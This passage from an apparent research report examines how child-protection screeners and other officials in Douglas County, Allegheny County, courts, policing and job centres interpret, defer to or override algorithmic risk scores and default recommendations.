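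Snow found five conditions that tended to accompany artificing, or combining the tool with judgment. Practitioners who did this generally understood the tool, accepted that human judgment has limits, saw some value in the tool, had a chance to suggest improvements and found that it mostly agreed with their expectations. Those who ignored the tool tended to show the reverse. It is hard to know which came first, because understanding a tool may lead someone to use it more, but someone who has decided to ignore it also has little reason to learn how it works. Snow regards agreement with expectations as a poor reason for trusting a tool because it allows confirmation bias. The Douglas County teams also treated agreement with their expectations as a reason to trust scores.

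### Why the recordings and the interviews differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies counting different things. Snow classified people and counted anyone who was sometimes willing to reconsider as artificing, while Eiermann and colleagues looked at decisions. If each of 13 workers changed one decision in 50 because of a score, all 13 would count as artificing, but a researcher who recorded 200 of their decisions would expect to see only four changes.

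Four of Snow's interviewees worked on intake teams in an American county that used a risk score in meetings, and some of their remarks resemble those in the Douglas County transcripts. One said that a score of 20 on a case she had decided not to pursue made her go back through it, though perhaps without changing her mind. She often guessed from a family's history that the score would be very high, and was usually right. Snow classified her as artificing. If a recording had shown her reviewing the case, finding a reason to keep her decision and moving on, the same behaviour would have counted as explaining away disagreement. Whether it was careful reconsideration or self-defence depends on how open she was to changing her mind, which neither interviews nor recordings measure well.

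People also describe their work differently when they aren't doing it. The designers of the tools in Snow's study set up the interviews and recommended combining the tools with professional judgment, so practitioners had some reason to say they did this. Memory may also skew their accounts, because a worker is more likely to remember the day a score changed her mind than the many days it did not.

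About three months before the launch in Douglas County, staff rehearsed with real past reports that the developers had scored. Vaithianathan and colleagues report a strong consensus that the scores helped teams think more critically and look beyond the immediate allegation, and several times staff said they would have thought differently without them. Later recordings of real meetings show little of this. But in the rehearsals, staff also learned what had happened to each family in the following months, so they could see when a score reflected something they had missed. Teams in real meetings didn't get this feedback, and nobody asked them to reflect on the tool.

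Recordings probably make scores look less influential than they are. A worker may weigh a score without mentioning it, or take it into account before it appears on the screen. If she expects a 19, she can argue for an investigation during the first discussion, and the score will then seem only to confirm the team's decision. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a report "because of the score", and the county planned to have two managers review high-scoring reports that teams wanted to close. Workers who know that someone will check may decide differently, and the transcript would not show a reversal made after the meeting.

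The recordings are better evidence of whether teams openly change their decisions after seeing a score, while the interviews are more useful for learning why a worker takes one score seriously and dismisses another. Neither the recordings nor the interviews support the idea that workers routinely defer to scores.

### One county in the tool's first months

Douglas County is an unusual place to study child protection. In 2018 it had the seventh-highest median household income of any US county and the lowest poverty rate in Colorado. Its teams also followed a familiar, structured discussion, which Eiermann and colleagues think may have discouraged deference to the score. Workers who decide alone or in a hurry might rely on the score more.

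The recordings date from soon after the launch, when workers still treated the score as an experiment. Familiarity could have made them trust it more or pay less attention to it. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports, but the effect was modest and faded over time, even though staff seemed to consult the tool more often. Haim and Vaithianathan could not tell whether workers had internalised what they learned from the scores or had stopped caring about them. Their evidence is also weaker than a randomised trial's because they compared morning meetings, where staff could see the score, with afternoon meetings, where they could not, and the two handled somewhat different reports.

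The transcripts also cover only how teams used an earlier version of the model, and a different kind of tool could change their discussions more. Eiermann and colleagues point to newer AI systems that can analyse the written allegation as well as old records. A team could not dismiss such a system's score by saying that the model had no information about the injury, though it could still argue that the model had misinterpreted the allegation.

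## What a risk score predicts and what workers think it predicts

Workers in Douglas County knew little about how their model worked, and many of their objections to its scores were guesses. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a similar tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), and researchers have asked them what they think its scores mean. The AFST estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years, but a screener has to decide whether the child is safe now and whether the county should investigate. A screener who disagrees with a score may therefore be judging something other than what the score predicts.

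### How the AFST produces a score

According to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the developers built the first version of the risk score from nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014. They could draw on 800 items of administrative data, such as earlier reports about the family. The first version predicted two events, a new report about the child and the child's removal from home. Later versions predict only removal. The county stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

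When a call comes in, the screener records the allegation, adds the relevant members of the household and checks their names against the county's data warehouse. The tool calculates a score from 1 to 20, shown on a bar from lower to higher risk. For some reports at either end of the scale, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" message instead of a number, along with a default decision. The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. The investigator assigned to a screened-in case does not see the score.

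The county launched the first version in August 2016 and the second in December 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The 2024 summary includes scores from a third version, starting in July 2019. The county's current web page describes the tool as in use but gives no version number, so it is unclear whether screeners in 2026 still use the third version.

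The county has also described the prediction target in different ways. In 2019 it said the tool predicted a later foster care placement, and in 2024 it said a judge ordering the child's removal, which is nearly the same event. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, defines the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Harm is different because a child can suffer it without anyone finding out. A screener who relied on this page would reasonably conclude that the score measures danger.

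### The question a screener has to answer

Screeners use the AFST only for what Pennsylvania calls general protective services reports, which a county may investigate or dismiss. The county must investigate the more urgent child protective services reports (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

Legally, the choice should still depend on whether someone's conduct harms a child or creates a substantial risk of imminent harm, which Haim and Vaithianathan describe as the usual basis for intervention. They acknowledge that the score in the western county they studied does not fully match this standard, because the model leaves out the facts of the current report. Vaithianathan led the team that developed the AFST, so she is conceding a limit of a kind of tool she favours.

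### What Allegheny screeners believed

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, on two visits within two weeks. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. Staff explained their thinking aloud as they decided, and all 13 gave interviews. Because the researchers observed so few decisions, the study is better evidence of what workers believed than of how often they followed a score.

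Although the tool was about five years old, most of the 13 workers interviewed knew very little about it. They remembered some training on running it and viewing the score, but few recalled being told what data it used or how it weighted them. One screener asked the interviewer to explain it. Allegheny County had deliberately withheld these details from staff because the tool's designers and administrators feared that staff would manipulate their entries to get the score they wanted. The rescoring of CANS assessments in Wisconsin shows that this fear was reasonable. But the county had also published the details online in the model's documentation.

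Screeners taught themselves instead. They bet on what a score would be, much as the Douglas County teams did, and talked over surprising scores in their open office. Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's records mattered. This gave them a fair idea of what affected the scores, but some results still surprised them. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 between runs with no apparent change in the data, and a screener compared using the tool to "religious faith".

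Kawakami and colleagues checked the workers' beliefs against the published documentation.

| What workers believed | What the documentation showed |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
| A family's contact with public services raises the score | Partly correct: substance abuse records raised it slightly, records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and welfare records had not counted since November 2018 |
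| More people on the report raise the score | Partly correct: more parents, alleged perpetrators or victims raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
| The current allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Wrong: since 2018 the model had included the broad type of allegation |

Workers relied on these beliefs to judge whether a score was too high or too low. They distrusted high scores for families with many "retaliation reports", in which separated parents keep reporting each other. In one case they overrode a high score that seemed to come from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another they screened in a low-scoring report because a possibly dangerous relative was visiting, which the tool could not take into account. These corrections make sense, but other objections were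 out of date, such as one supervisor's belief that receiving public assistance pushed scores up.

Not telling screeners how the score was calculated did not fully prevent manipulation either. One participant knew that the type of allegation affected the score, and avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them if that might raise the score unfairly.

Better knowledge of the inputs would not have settled the disagreement about purpose. Screeners and supervisors said they based their decisions on evidence of immediate danger. Some thought predicting the next two years was not their job. Others were willing to consider long-term risk but did not know how to combine it with the allegation they were screening. One supervisor worried that screeners would read "risk" as immediate danger.

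All the supervisors and four of the screeners said they used the score when they were unsure. One supervisor described an "iffy" report where a high score settled the decision to investigate. Using the score this way makes sense when the doubt is about a long family history. A high score can't show whether a child's bruise came from a fall, but it may still make the screener feel more certain.

In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), a companion study of possible new screens for the tool, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues asked five of the workers whether the AFST might be predicting a different kind of risk from the one they assessed. All five agreed. Two said they considered risk over days to months, and one of them explained that screeners ask whether a child will be harmed, not whether the child will be removed. The question was leading, and the sample was small and came from one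 office, but workers made the same complaint in the main interviews.

### What a score of 20 means in numbers

Of 100 Douglas County children with the top risk score of 20, about 35 would enter care within 24 months. Of 100 children with scores below 9, fewer than five would, so the top score carries at least seven times the risk of those low scores. Because scores run from 1 to 20, they are easy to mistake for marks out of 20. A worker who took a score of 20 to mean that the child will be removed would be wrong about two times in three.

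The same label can also mean very different things from place to place. In the western county, Haim and Vaithianathan followed 12,243 cases, each a child named in a report, after the tool's launch. Their figures imply about 226 removals within 720 days, or 1.8 percent. The tool had put 2,071 of the cases in its highest category, "very high" risk. Even if every removal had come from that category, only 11 percent of its cases would have ended in removal. In California, by contrast, researchers tested a model that rated 7 percent of children "very high risk", and 74.9 percent of those children entered foster care, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The two groups of children probably differed a great deal, but workers who see only the words "very high" can't tell which kind of group they are dealing with.

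"High risk" can also sound like "urgent". In the western county, about 26 of the 226 removals, or roughly one in nine, came within 75 days of the report. This is about the share expected if removals were spread evenly over the two years. If the same were true in Douglas County, about four of every 100 children with a score of 20 would enter care in the first 75 days. Children with that score may well need attention, but the score alone does not show that they need it this week.

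The score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and the model treats all removals alike, whatever led to them. It does not measure how badly the child might be hurt. A toddler whose parents keep relapsing into drug use may be more likely to enter care than a child with a broken arm whose family is new to the agency.

Workers may also take a high score as evidence that the allegation is true. If a teacher in Douglas County truthfully reported a beating and an angry former partner invented one about the same family on the same day, both reports would get the same score. A history of violence can make a new allegation more believable, but a worker would have to read the family's history to know whether it contained any violence.

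### Four gaps between the score and the decision

One gap is between removal from home, which the score predicts, and maltreatment, which workers may take it to predict. The two overlap, but either can happen without the other. In the California test, three quarters of the highest-risk children entered foster care, while only a third had a substantiated allegation of abuse. Neglect probably explains much of the difference. An Allegheny supervisor pointed out that children may also enter care because a single mother has died. Other children suffer serious harm but stay at home because the person who hurt them has left. One screener added that the purpose of investigating is to avoid placement. If an investigation brings help and the child stays at home, the decision to investigate was good, but the high score will look like a false alarm.

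The prediction period is also too long for the screener's purpose. The supervisor who mentioned the mother's death suggested judging screening decisions only by what happens in the following 90 days, because later events have less and less to do with the original report.

The models also use little or no information about the allegation itself. The Douglas County model leaves it out, and the AFST includes only its category, such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict". The category doesn't record how serious the alleged problem was, whether the caller saw it or whether the caller has a grudge. Screeners spend much of their time on the phone finding out these things.

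The last gap is the hardest to see in the data, because the outcome the score predicts is partly a record of what the agency itself does. One Allegheny screener said that involvement with the agency was bound to increase the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) addresses this objection in an entry on whether the AFST just predicts the child welfare system's own decisions.

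Suppose caseworkers investigate two groups of 100 children each, and the groups are in equal danger. They distrust the parents in the first group more, so 20 of those children enter care, compared with 10 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate the first group as twice as risky. It will also appear accurate when developers test it on later cases, as long as caseworkers keep making the same distinction. Saxena and colleagues cite research suggesting that a worker's opinion of risk may sometimes account for most of the variation in which children are removed.

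Allegheny County has some protection against this. A judge has to order the removal, and investigators don't see the score, so a 20 can't directly influence what they recommend. The second version of the model also estimated the chance of removal for children whose reports the county investigates, which reduces the effect of uneven screening. But a judge hears only the cases the agency brings to court, so these safeguards can't remove the influence of investigators' uneven judgments.

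### The argument over predicting two years ahead

The AFST's designers chose the long time span because they expected screeners to concentrate on the immediate allegation and wanted the score to add what screeners were likely to miss. Neglect often does harm through repetition, and a call that sounds minor may be the tenth of its kind. Before the county had the tool, screeners could look up a family's records but didn't have time to read and interpret all of them. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that these screeners sent nearly half of the lowest-risk cases to investigation and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. These figures are weaker evidence of screener error than they seem, because the county sorted the cases by the tool's own measure of risk. For example, a screener who closed a high-scoring report about a teenager skipping school may have been right.

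Haim and Vaithianathan add the legal argument that a model trained on removals may indirectly capture some of the standards that a hurried screening team would struggle to apply. The teams they studied had no more than about 15 minutes per report on average, while a decision to remove a child rests on a fuller investigation and more legal scrutiny. They also found that the teams' decisions did not predict removal, and that a policy based on the score would have done better.

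Kawakami and colleagues reply that such comparisons may judge workers on a task they are not performing. A screener trying to find out whether a child is safe tonight can do that well even if her decisions don't predict a court order 18 months later. Good screening could even make decisions less predictive of removals, if investigated families get help and keep their children. One screener raised another objection. She had understood that the tool would find families who slip through the cracks, but she saw it flag families the agency already knew well, who were "tripping on every single crack".

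Injuries are better evidence for the AFST developers' case than removals, because they depend less on the agency's own decisions. The developers linked the tool's scores to hospital records and found that 14.5 of every 100 children who scored 20 had a hospital visit for an injury, compared with 4.9 of every 100 who scored 10 or below. The figures include accidents, and most of the highest-scoring children had no such visit. Still, a threefold difference in injuries would be unlikely if the score reflected only the agency's habits. The result is therefore some evidence that the score predicts harm as well as removal, but it does not help a screener decide whether the current allegation is true or meets the legal standard.

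### Whether training or redesign would help

In April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said it planned to create a training module on the science behind the tool and to give screeners feedback on which kinds of override improve or weaken results. It was also considering showing several scores for different outcomes instead of one. Training should correct plain errors, such as the belief that the tool still uses welfare records. It would probably do less for screeners who know that the tool predicts removal and think that is the wrong outcome to predict.

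The design study offers some evidence of what workers would accept. Kawakami and colleagues showed 12 workers up to ten ideas each, some as descriptions and others as sketches. Six of eight liked a screen listing the factors that the tool had and had not considered. All eight who saw a version that let them add or remove factors expected it to help, for instance by letting them leave out a dead relative. Such a control could again let workers steer the score. To address this, workers suggested showing supervisors both the original and the adjusted score, and one supervisor also wanted a written reason. Unlike the rescoring in Wisconsin, which left no trace, this would make the changes visible to supervisors.

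Displays of uncertainty were less successful. When the researchers drew a probability curve over the score, one screener took it to show how well founded the earlier reports about the family were. Two supervisors would have used only the curve's peak. Similarly, teams in Douglas County had removal percentages on the screen but hardly discussed them. Experiments in other settings have found that explanations can also make people rely too much on a tool, even when it is badly wrong.

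Six of nine workers thought it would be at least somewhat useful to see what had happened in similar past cases, but one supervisor objected, "I'm not dealing with your neighbor." This objection applies to statistical prediction in general, so a clearer display would not resolve it.

Developers could instead change what the score predicts. A 90-day window would be closer to the screener's question, but it would include few removals. In the western county, 12,243 cases produced only about 26 removals in 75 days, far too few for a model to find reliable patterns. A single county might have to pool its data with others or predict a more common event, such as a new report, which Allegheny County has already tried and dropped. Showing several scores side by side might be more practical, though screeners who struggle to interpret one score could find several even harder.

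Recent field evidence suggests that experience with a tool is not enough. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, managers told the leaders of screening meetings to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise deliberate as before, and the score's effect on decisions faded.

The gap may matter less if workers know which part of the question the score covers. *Better Together?*, the trial in which access to a score shifted investigations towards children at greater risk, starts from the idea that people may have information the algorithm lacks. On this view, a score that only repeated the screener's judgment would be useless, so some difference between the two questions is an advantage. But the trial compared teams with and without a tool. Neither it nor the other field studies compared trained screeners with untrained ones, or a new display with an old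 one. Allegheny County could compare trained and untrained screeners when it introduces its training module, by training half of them first and asking both halves what a score of 20 means.

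## How optional advice becomes the usual decision

A screener who thinks the AFST predicts the wrong thing can disregard most of its scores. This is harder at the top of the scale, where Allegheny County attaches a default decision to the score. Staff don't have to accept the default, but rejecting it takes extra time, leaves a record and may look bad if someone later hurts the child. As a result, even workers who don't trust the tool may defer to it.

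### The AFST's high-risk protocol

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) describes the high-risk protocol, which covers reports that score 18 or more when at least one child is 16 or younger. The software sets the default decision to screen in, but an intake supervisor can override it and close the report. The screener sees a message instead of the score, so she can't tell an 18 from a 20.

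Under the low-risk protocol, the software instead sets the default decision to screen out. Since October 2019, this protocol has covered reports that score 12 or less when every child is at least seven. For all other reports, the software shows a score and sets no default.

The default to investigate high-risk reports seems harder to override than the default to close low-risk ones. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, report that staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to close a high-risk-protocol report but not to investigate a low-risk one. The stricter rule therefore applies to the decision that could leave a child in danger. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince instead describe supervisors overriding both defaults.

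From 2016, the first version of the tool had a similar rule, which the county called "auto screen-in". Staff and researchers have also called it "mandatory screen-in", although it never obliged anyone to investigate. The name evidently caused confusion. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) has entries on whether a "mandatory screen-in" score always mandates an investigation and whether caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score".

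### How often supervisors override the default

Supervisors override both protocols "regularly", according to the county's research summary, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The earliest figure comes from a footnote in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed the default for 61 percent of the reports that the tool marked for automatic screen-in and overrode it for the other 39 percent.

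Departures were less common under the later version. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared screening from October 2019 onwards with screening from January 2015 to July 2016, before the county had any tool. They scored the older reports retrospectively to compare families in the same risk category. The table gives the share of children whose reports the county screened in.

| Score category | Default | Before any tool | With the later version |
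|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | Screen out | 31% | 19% |
| Low | None | 36% | 27% |
| Medium | None | 47% | 40% |
| High | None | 52% | 53% |
| High-risk protocol | Screen in | 51% | 82% |

In the high-risk-protocol group, the county closed the reports in 928 of 5,113 instances, or about 18 percent. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier override rate of 39 percent, because the two cover different versions of the tool and count different things. The later evaluation also treats reports about a child within 14 days of each other as one episode, and counts the episode as screened in if staff investigated any of them. This could hide a few overrides, though more than 95 percent of episodes contained only one report.

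The jump in the bottom row of the table is much larger than any other change. Families in the "high" category had scores just below the threshold, and screening of their reports hardly changed. This suggests that the default had an effect beyond the information in the score. But workers elsewhere have reacted mainly to extreme scores even without a default, so some of the jump might have happened anyway.

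The county also changed other policies. From July 2019 it usually did a full investigation of new reports about families with an open case, and these families may well have high scores. The pandemic disrupted the second half of the later period. When Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for differences in the children, the time of year, open cases and the pandemic, the increase in the high-risk-protocol group shrank from 31 to 21 percentage points. The "high" category still showed no clear change.

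Rittenhouse and colleagues left out families with open cases and used only reports made before October 2019, and they also found that screening in rose mainly at the highest scores. Two of the three researchers built the AFST and still work with the county, so they have a stake in the results. However, the evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who did not build the tool, supports the same conclusion.

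### What it costs to disagree

With the default in place, a screener needs a reason not to investigate a family, rather than a reason to investigate. She also has to persuade a supervisor, who will then have to defend the decision not to investigate. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that screeners who saw no safety concern in a high-risk-protocol report would ask, "do I have to assign this?" The answer was no, but screeners who had to ask already saw following the default as normal.

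Overriding the high-risk protocol also takes time, because the supervisor has to write an explanation in a text box. The tool's designers wanted this step to make supervisors slow down and think, and to collect feedback on scores that might be wrong. The supervisors found it tedious and saw little value in it. A supervisor who accepts the default doesn't have to explain why, even if she has thought just as hard about the case. The rule therefore prompts reflection only from people who have already decided to disagree, and some of them may drop the objection to avoid the work.

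Requiring a supervisor's approval is easier to justify, because a second person may catch a screener's mistake and closing a report about a child at high risk is a serious decision. The requirement also makes the supervisor personally answerable for each departure from the default. Before 2016, screeners mainly gathered information and supervisors made the decisions. Under the new procedure, screeners also recommend an outcome, so a supervisor who wants to close a high-scoring report may have to reject both the default and a colleague's advice. Even if the screener agrees, the supervisor alone has to sign the override.

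Monitoring lets managers see a pattern in these separate choices. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues about monthly meetings at which the county's analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden the high-risk protocol. The workers did not know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but felt that they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. "Someone's watching," one supervisor said. Another did not want to be "accused of not using the tool". Some screeners and supervisors admitted that they sometimes followed the AFST against their own best judgment.

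An unstated limit on overrides may put more pressure on workers than a stated one. If managers announced that they would review the reasons whenever overrides passed 25 percent, supervisors would know that staying below that rate would not prompt a review. Without a figure, they might worry that any override could. A count of overrides also does not show whether they were right, so a supervisor who correctly overrides the tool to close ten reports in a month looks worse than one who follows it and sends ten families to investigators for no good reason.

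Investigators pushed the other way, for fewer investigations, because they had to do the extra work. One screener estimated that following the tool in every case would require at least 50 percent more caseworkers. The researchers watched a supervisor close a report that scored 13, partly to spare the caseworkers. She said investigators had complained about high-risk-protocol reports she had screened in under pressure. Investigators don't see the score, so she couldn't easily explain her decisions to them, and they may not know why they are visiting some families.

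Workers would have more reason to explain why a score was wrong if doing so improved the tool. But some said that they never heard back about their feedback, and others that the replies explained why the score was right. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one said. Several had stopped sending feedback. Workers also believed that they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, partly because they had got used to it and partly because they no longer expected objections to change anything. If overrides fell because workers had given up objecting, a manager could easily think that they trusted the tool more.

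The interviews can't show how many decisions these pressures changed, and not every change was for the worse. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before the AFST, staff were more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than reports involving white children with similar scores. After the county introduced the tool, the gap among the highest-scoring reports shrank by six percentage points, or about 65 percent. When a default is hard to reject, staff may have less room to act on prejudice as well as on good judgment. The default can also lead to unnecessary investigations. In the same group, there was a rise in the share of reports that staff screened in but where no child entered foster care within six months. Some of those families may have benefited from help at home, so the increase doesn't show how many investigations were mistakes.

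### Fear of blame

Workers also have to consider what will happen to them if a decision turns out badly. A screener who closes a report rarely learns what became of the child, but Rittenhouse and colleagues note that when a child dies or nearly dies, staff may hear about mistakes such as closing the report. Screeners are unlikely to hear in the same way about an investigation that upset a family for nothing. From the little feedback they get, they therefore learn to fear wrongly closing a report more than investigating needlessly.

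The high-risk protocol adds to this fear because an override leaves written proof that the supervisor saw the warning and rejected it. If she follows the default and the investigation finds nothing, she can point to the protocol. An override is harder to defend after a child has been hurt, even if it was reasonable given what she knew at the time.

The best evidence that recommendations work partly by shifting blame comes from American bail hearings. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithmic recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommendations for lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. If judges would otherwise have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases, the recommendation would raise that number to between 65 and 70. McKay (2025) explains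 in *Who decides* that the change occurred even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

Albright argues that the recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the release followed official advice. Alternatively, a judge who doesn't know what to make of a risk score may treat the recommendation as an expert's interpretation of it. Both effects would make decisions more lenient.

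Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Public scrutiny is a more likely reason than a better understanding of the algorithm, which presumably would not have disappeared within weeks. Rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed, so the extra deference brought little benefit to the public.

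Fear of blame would also explain an asymmetry in Allegheny County, although call screeners don't stand for election and neither study of judges covers child protection. A worker who fears blame has good reason to accept the high-risk default, which is to investigate, but less reason to accept the low-risk default, which is to close a report that might later prove serious. The high-risk default should therefore change more decisions, and it did. After the adjustments by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, screening in rose by 21 percentage points under the high-risk protocol and fell by only 7 under the low-risk protocol. It also fell by 4 to 5 points in the low and medium categories, which had no default. The stricter approval rule for closing high-risk reports may also explain some of the difference.

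### Job centres, police, visas and nursing care

The same pressures arise with tools that otherwise have little in common with the AFST. In Poland, job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. Counsellors could change a profile, but Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska found that they seldom did. Like caseworkers with assessment forms, however, counsellors entered the answers that produced the profile, so they could get a different result without recording an override.

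Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. The risk level affects how much protection she gets. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers usually kept the level the system assigned. They could raise it but not lower it, so the rules let them disagree in only one direction. An officer who accepts a level that is too low avoids extra work and can point to the system if asked why, but the woman may get too little protection. Under the AFST's high-risk protocol, by contrast, deferring to the tool leads to more intervention.

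The UK Home Office used a streaming tool that labelled visa applications green, amber or red. Officials still decided each application, but they gave the red ones more scrutiny. The borders inspectorate warned that the tool could in practice make the decision. An official who sees a red label may read an ambiguous bank statement as a reason for refusal, while one who sees a green label may not read it closely. The label can thus shape the official's own judgement without anyone overriding it. The Home Office withdrew the tool in 2020 while facing a legal challenge.

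The pressure to follow the tool was strongest at naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. Its software predicted how long older patients would need care in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within a narrow margin of the prediction, and that those who missed the target risked discipline. According to this reporting, naviHealth's staff had a target, while workers in Allegheny County had to guess how much disagreement managers would tolerate. A naviHealth case manager who thought a patient needed another two weeks would have had to weigh the patient's recovery against her own performance record.

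Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company had used the predictions to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. The company denies that the software makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those based on the insurance contracts to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

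### What a 1 percent override rate can mean

An override rate alone can't show whether staff trust a tool or follow it blindly, though managers often cite it as evidence of one or the other. Suppose a tool recommends a decision in 1,000 cases in each of two offices, and workers in each override it in 10, a rate of 1 percent. In the first office, workers judging independently would have disagreed with the tool in 200 cases, so the override rate misses 190 of those disagreements. In the second, they would have disagreed in only 10 cases, and they overrode the tool in all 10.

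If workers would independently disagree with the recommendation in a share *d* of cases and they override it in a share *r*, the share of disagreements that has disappeared is 1 − *r*/*d*. This assumes that workers override only when they would have disagreed anyway. The agency can calculate *r* from its records, but not *d*, because once a worker has seen the recommendation, nobody can observe what she would have decided without it.

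Allegheny County is unusual in having a rough estimate of *d*. Before the tool existed, staff closed about 49 percent of the reports that would have come under the high-risk protocol. With the protocol they closed 18 percent, so about 63 percent of the expected disagreements disappeared. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's adjusted figures are 44 percent expected and 23 percent actual, so just under half disappeared. Even with a seemingly healthy override rate of about one in five, the county may have lost as many disagreements as it recorded, whereas the second office in the example had a far lower rate and had lost none.

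These estimates use decisions from 2015 and 2016 as a guide to what workers would have decided without the tool in 2020, but staff, policies and families had all changed by then. Comparing workers in the same period is safer, as in *Better Together?*, where the researchers gave randomly chosen child protection teams access to a score. The agency can calculate scores for the other teams' cases without showing them, then count how often those teams' decisions differ from what the tool would suggest. Since the score in that trial came without a default, the trial shows the effect of information, not of a protocol like Allegheny County's.

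An agency can also ask workers to record a decision before they see the recommendation, as the Douglas County teams did. This gives the agency *d* for the same people and cases. Guessing the score or expecting a manager to check may still influence the first decision, but the agency can see how often workers change their decisions and in which direction.

Researchers could separate the effect of a default from the effect of the score by comparing reports that score 17 with reports that score 18. The families should be nearly alike, but only the second group comes under the high-risk protocol. If staff screen in a much larger share of the reports that score 18, the protocol is probably the reason. This comparison would work only if staff can't move a report across the threshold, for example by adding a relative with a long record.

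Even a good estimate of *d* doesn't explain the lost disagreements. A supervisor may have noticed something in the family's history that the protocol prompted her to read, or she may have wanted to avoid the text box and the monthly meeting. The agency could ask experienced screeners who don't know the score to review a sample of the reports that staff screened in by default. Suppose they would have closed 20 of 100. The agency could then ask the original supervisors, in confidence and soon after the decision, what had persuaded them to investigate those 20 families. If they pointed to facts in the file, the protocol had probably helped them to think again. If they mostly said that an override was not worth the trouble, the agency would need to make overriding less work.

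## Avoidance and token compliance in courts, policing and job centres

A supervisor in Allegheny County who rejects the tool's default has to explain why in writing. Many American judges can ignore a risk score without giving a reason, and a journalist can close the window that displays reader statistics. People with this much independence have less need to defer to a tool they distrust or to argue with it, so researchers have studied what they do instead.

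For an article published in 2017, Angèle Christin observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015. From 2015 she also studied three American criminal courts and a French one. She interviewed people in both fields, including reporters, editors, judges, defence lawyers and probation officers. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), newsroom managers had every employee's computer fitted with programs such as Chartbeat, which counts an article's visitors and the time they spend on it. Managers encouraged writers to follow their own figures, but some writers avoided the programs on principle. One found the figures stressful and tried not to get "too wrapped up in that".

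Many judges and prosecutors likewise did not use tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. A former prosecutor preferred to look at "actual behaviors" and considered the data behind the tools controversial. The writer mainly wanted to avoid the stress and did not complain about accuracy. An observer who saw only that neither used the software could not have known that their reasons differed.

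### Foot-dragging and data obfuscation

*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) combines ethnographies of a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Staff in both places feared that the software would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely. Some responded with foot-dragging, or using a tool as little and as late as possible without openly refusing. Others turned to data obfuscation, which *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes as manipulating a system's data to make it useless.

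Workers can obscure data only if they have some control over it. Judges seldom enter the data behind a risk score, so they have little opportunity to manipulate it. They also have little need to, because they can disregard the score. Pretrial officers have more opportunity because they interview defendants and enter the answers. Earlier research describes court officers who adjusted the criteria until the score matched their own opinion, much as caseworkers do with assessment forms. In *Overriding (In)justice*, an ethnography of how frontline staff administer pretrial assessments, Riley (2024) concludes that such tools are unlikely to guarantee racial or economic equity in the long term.

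The police department had a stricter hierarchy, and its officers were under more direct pressure to use the software than the court staff, who could ignore theirs without consequences. Brayne and Christin also argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone accountable. Pruss found some support for this in Pennsylvania, where probation officers had much discretion in preparing background reports for judges. In one county, these reports also recommended a sentence.

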